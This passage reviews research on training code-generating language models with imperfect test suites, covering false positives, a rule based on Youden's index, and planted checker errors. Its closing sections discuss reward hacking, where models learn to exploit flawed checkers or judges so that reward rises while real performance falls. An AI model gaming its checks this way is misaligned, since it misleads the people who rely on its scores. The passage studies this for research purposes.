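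False positives could do lasting harm if the model learned to produce them more often. It had some opportunity to learn this, because in about 12% of the Qwen model's groups where the original tests accepted at least one program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to false positives. But the share of false positives among rewarded programs barely changed, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.

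Zhang concludes that the weak tests mostly rewarded errors the models already made and did not teach them new ones. To check this, Zhang sampled the untrained models on 11 tasks where the trained models kept producing a characteristic output that the extra tests reject. On 9 of the 11 tasks, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as it was after training. Other ways of counting give 7 or 10 tasks. But Zhang's audit traced most or all of the failures on at least three of the 11 tasks to faults in the extra tests, so part of this evidence concerns correct programs.

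The reward calculation helps explain why the errors didn't spread. Correct programs and false positives in the same group get the same advantage, so only groups without a correct program push the model from right answers towards wrong ones.

Because 400 steps might be too few for the errors to grow, Zhang preregistered a second experiment with new 800-step runs of the DeepSeek and Llama models, using three seeds for each set of tests. The main measure was the share of groups in which every accepted program was a false positive. That share didn't grow in either model, while scores on the held-out tasks continued to rise. The result is much firmer for DeepSeek, because the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points in Llama. Both models trained on the same 250 tasks as before, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks.

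### Why the results might differ

Chance could account for some of the smaller gains from better tests. The spread across Zhang's five seeds implies that two runs would typically differ by about 0.8 points by chance alone. Wang and colleagues found gains of about that size, 0.7 points on easy problems and 1.1 on hard ones. Noise may be greater with other models and benchmarks, but it would have to be far greater to explain the 7.47-point gain from CodeContests-O.

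Zhang's runs were also small. The pass rates and the number of rewarded programs imply that the model wrote only 6,400 programs in each 400-step run, or two groups of eight per step. Each task therefore came up about three times in 400 steps and about six times in 800, so training had few chances to reinforce any particular wrong program. He et al. sampled 32 programs per problem with a batch size of 32. If the batch size counts problems, their model wrote about 100,000 programs in 100 steps.

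Bad programs also make up a larger share of what contest tests accept. On average, about 39% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's programs that TACO's tests accepted were wrong or too slow. In Zhang's experiment the figure was 15%, or 7% counting only programs that are truly wrong. Many of the contest errors are slow programs, which Zhang doesn't count as truly wrong. A model rewarded for trying every possibility can do the same on the next contest problem, whereas misreading one short exercise probably has little effect on others.

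Finally, better contest tests fix many false negatives (correct programs that fail the tests), and Zhang's experiment had few to fix. Only 1.25% of the programs that passed the extra tests failed the original ones. The old CodeContests tests rejected correct programs far more often, so some of the improvement from better contest tests could come from rewarding correct programs that previously earned nothing. That can't explain the gain from CodeContests+ 1x to 5x, because the model improved even though the larger suite rejected slightly more correct programs.

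## How accurate a verifier has to be

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived a general rule for how many wrong verdicts a model can tolerate when the verifier errs at random. A few training runs on particular datasets can't show this in general.

### A rule for random errors

The rule depends on one number, J = TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's index. Perfect tests have a J of 1. Tests that accept wrong programs as often as correct ones have a J of 0 and are no more informative than a coin toss.

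Let p be the chance that the model writes a wrong program for a given problem. On average, a correct program receives a reward of TPR and a wrong one receives FPR. The tests accept a share q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR of all programs, so the standard deviation of the rewards is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)). Because GRPO divides by this standard deviation, the average advantage of a correct program is J/σ(p) higher than that of a wrong one, where J = TPR − FPR.

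Next, write the model's tendency to produce wrong programs as a score z, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each program moves z by its advantage times the effect of z on the log of that program's probability. This effect is 1 − p for a wrong program and −p for a correct one. Averaging over the programs the model writes, z changes at a rate of −η × p(1 − p) × J/σ(p), where η is the learning rate. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

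dp/dt = −η × (J / σ(p)) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right is positive except J and the minus sign. If J is above 0, wrong programs become steadily rarer and eventually disappear. If J is 0, their share stays the same on average. If J is below 0, they replace the correct ones. As long as J is positive, errors in the test suite affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

The derivation assumes small training steps, groups large enough for averages to be reliable, and a model that sometimes writes a correct program. It also assumes that every wrong program has the same chance of passing each time. Rad and colleagues keep this last assumption when they extend the equation to many different correct and wrong programs. Their extension multiplies the speed by a positive factor.

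The equation leaves out a penalty, common in GRPO, for drifting too far from the starting model. With the penalty, the share of wrong programs at which training settles depends on J, so even in theory the endpoint is the same only without the penalty. The training runs by He and colleagues and by Zhang didn't use it.

### Testing the boundary

Rad and colleagues tested the rule by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the results of the problems' own tests as correct, then randomly flipped the verdicts on individual programs at fixed rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. In the table, the false negative rate (FNR) is 1 − TPR.

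| J | FPR | FNR | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the rule. The model improved at every positive J, barely changed at 0 and lost nearly all its ability at −0.1. The claim that the endpoint is the same has less support. At a J of 0.7, the model finished 2.2 points behind the one trained on perfect verdicts, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge that their runs were too short to show whether it would catch up.

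The two settings with a J of 0.3 gave different results, which the equation can explain through σ(p). Early in training, about 87% of programs are wrong. If the tests accept all correct programs and 70% of wrong ones, most programs pass, so a correct one gets only a small advantage. If they accept 30% of correct programs and no wrong ones, few programs pass, and those that do get a large advantage. The equation predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast in the second case. Rad and colleagues instead link the result to the final stage of training, but at that stage their equation predicts faster learning with the tests that accept all correct programs.

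With real tests, J can be negative on a single problem where a wrong expected output makes the suite reject every correct program. If the suite accepts programs that make the same mistake as the faulty oracle program, training on that problem teaches the mistake.

### Different speeds, same predicted endpoint

He et al. compared two ways of making tests for problems that have no human-written solution, and the error rates of both methods can be put into the equation. In AceCoder, an earlier method, a language model writes about 20 complete tests, including the expected outputs. A second model then writes a solution, and the method discards any tests this solution fails.

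He et al. instead had a model write a slow, simple solution that tries every possibility, and used it to produce the outputs for ten small but tricky inputs. They added one input of maximum size, which a program passes if it finishes in time. They measured both methods on 165 AtCoder problems, with 50 programs for each.

| Tests | FPR | FNR | J | Time to go from 10% to 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
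| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| HardTests method | 17.7% | 2.2% | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| AceCoder | 32.5% | 2.6% | 0.65 | 1.66 |

The last column comes from solving the equation for p, with the time for perfect tests set to 1. A model trained with AceCoder's tests would need about 24% more time than one trained with the HardTests method, but both would end up writing only correct programs. The difference in speed is largest on hard problems. Learning is 19% faster with the HardTests method when half the programs are wrong, and 38% faster when 90% are wrong.

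### Why an average misleads

Error rates averaged over many problems can hide problems from which the model learns nothing. In one of the 165 problems, a cafeteria sells up to 100,000 main dishes and as many side dishes, and the task is to find the most expensive pair on offer. AceCoder's tests never include more than five of either, so a slow program that checks every pair passes. If the model writes only correct programs and slow ones like this, the tests accept them all, so TPR and FPR are both 1, J is 0 and every advantage is zero. Recall doesn't reveal this failure, because a suite that accepts every program has a recall of 100%, as He and colleagues point out.

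Suppose a dataset has 100 equally hard problems, 80 with perfect tests and 20 with tests that accept every program. The average FPR is 20% and the average J is 0.8. A second dataset has the same averages, but its tests accept a random fifth of the wrong programs on every problem. According to the rule, a model trained on the second dataset eventually solves all 100 problems. A model trained on the first gets no useful signal from the 20 problems with faulty tests, and can improve on them only by applying what it learns from the other 80. J is also close to 0 on the CodeContests problems whose tests reject nearly every program, correct or not.

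### Random errors over a longer run

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. Each time a problem came up, they inverted every test result for the whole group of programs with a set probability. The table shows the average reward on 90 validation problems late in training, scored with the correct test results. The model scored 0.487 before training.

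| Groups inverted | Score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

When up to 20% of verdicts were inverted, the measured loss for Plesner and colleagues' model was always below 1 point, although the intervals include losses of 3 or 4 points. Inverting 20% of verdicts gives a J of 0.6, lower than the 0.7 at which Rad and colleagues' model lost more than a quarter of its improvement. Training length may explain much of this difference. Plesner and colleagues' model saw each problem about 33 times, compared with twice for Rad and colleagues', so it had time to catch up if it learned more slowly. That fits the idea that random errors mainly slow learning.

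Inverting a whole group is also a mild error, because it exactly reverses every advantage. With 20% of groups inverted, the average update is still in the right direction, at 60% of full strength. Errors on individual programs are more disruptive because they change which programs in a group look best. When Plesner and colleagues inverted results at a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.883 for whole groups, 0.863 for individual programs and 0.852 for individual tests. The program and test scores come from only two runs each.

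The reward also included a penalty for any response without a properly marked block of code. This penalty stayed accurate throughout, so the model could learn to format its answers even when the test results were inverted. Plesner and colleagues can't tell how much of the model's improvement came from formatting rather than programming.

### Errors that repeat

A weak test suite's inputs are fixed, so a wrong program that passes once will pass every time and receive the same reward as a correct one. If the suite's errors were random instead, the wrong program would sometimes fail and receive less reward on average.

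This can change the endpoint even when J starts out high. Suppose 10% of a model's programs for a problem are correct, 20% share a mistake that the tests never catch, and 70% share one that they always catch. The FPR is 20/90, or 22%, and J is 0.78, close to the figure for the HardTests method. As training removes the programs that fail, programs with the uncaught mistake make up a growing share of the wrong ones, so the FPR rises towards 100% and J falls towards 0.

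Rad and colleagues found that when their equations include several kinds of correct program, the kind that is most common at the start displaces the others. A mistake that always passes earns the same reward as a correct program, so it can displace correct programs in the same way if it starts out more common. In this example, the share of correct programs rises from 10% to about 17%, then declines as the more common mistake takes over. Real models don't choose among three fixed programs, but the example shows that a positive J at the start doesn't guarantee success.

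In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted repeatable errors in a checker for problems that involved adding or subtracting several long decimals. They trained two models for 500 steps and tested them on 500 new problems.

| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B pass@1 | OLMo3-7B pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
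| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. Repeatable false negatives did little harm here because the models learned to use another format. Repeatable false positives stopped progress early or destroyed the models' ability. Models rewarded for the polite word added it and mostly kept doing the arithmetic properly, but once nearly every response earned a reward, the rewards did little to improve them. Models rewarded for the programming word wrote code they couldn't run and then gave an arbitrary number.

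The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm training. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, so that it accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. This checker made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo.

They also trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Training collapsed when the phrase was common at the start and responses containing it were usually worse than average. It plateaued when those responses were usually better than average. Rarer phrases from worse responses tended to disappear during training and did no harm.

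Errors did less damage when they were less consistent. When the programming word made the checker accept a wrong answer only half the time, training was almost as good as with a perfect checker. This fits Rad and colleagues' rule, because a wrong answer with the word then earns half as much reward on average as a correct one, rather than the same amount.

### How closely planted errors resemble weak tests

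Egashira and colleagues didn't test code generation, and their planted words worked on every problem. In the experiment that accepted answers within 10%, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, after the model had practiced one habit on about 3,200 different questions. A missing test in a test suite usually rewards a mistake on only one problem, so the model has far fewer chances to learn it. Zhang's training runs had gaps of this kind, and false positives didn't become more common in them.

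Slow programs are probably the closest natural equivalent of a planted error, since the same habit can earn a reward on many problems. Their answers are correct, so they are more like the nearly correct numbers that led to a plateau than the arbitrary numbers that led to collapse. No experiment here tested this comparison directly.

Using an accurate checker on some training steps may help. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on every tenth step, which mostly prevented the plateaus. To prevent the collapse, they had to use the perfect checker on every second step. For contest problems, official judges are too slow to score every program, but using them on a small share of training steps might be feasible.

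### From lucky mistakes to reward hacking

A false positive can come from an ordinary mistake that the tests happen to miss. In *reward hacking*, the model instead learns to exploit flaws in the tests, because this earns more reward than attempting the task. A single program may not be enough to tell which happened. As training continues, hacking should make false positives more common, and the reward should rise while real performance stalls or falls.

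Egashira and colleagues' experiments show that lucky mistakes can develop into hacking. The untrained models produced the rewarded patterns by chance, and training then made those patterns routine. But a model can't learn a trick it never tries, so an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote the programming word during training learned as well as it would have with a perfect checker.

Plesner and colleagues saw a similar warning sign in code generation when they had a language model judge predict whether each test would pass instead of running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward kept rising while the true validation score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869. The researchers ran each judge only once and didn't identify any specific trick for fooling the judge.

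Zhang looked for reward hacking under ordinary weak tests and found no sign of it. On the task with the largest persistent false-positive problem, all 55 programs judged truly wrong were different, so the model hadn't settled on one wrong program that passed the tests. A search of the false positives from all three models also found no typical signs of hacking. The result doesn't show what happens when one shortcut works across thousands of contest problems.

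Zhang cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model that learned to hack its rewards became misaligned more broadly. Zhang attributes this effect to the cheating involved. Ordinary mistakes that get past weak tests don't involve cheating, but Zhang's experiment didn't test whether that makes them safe.
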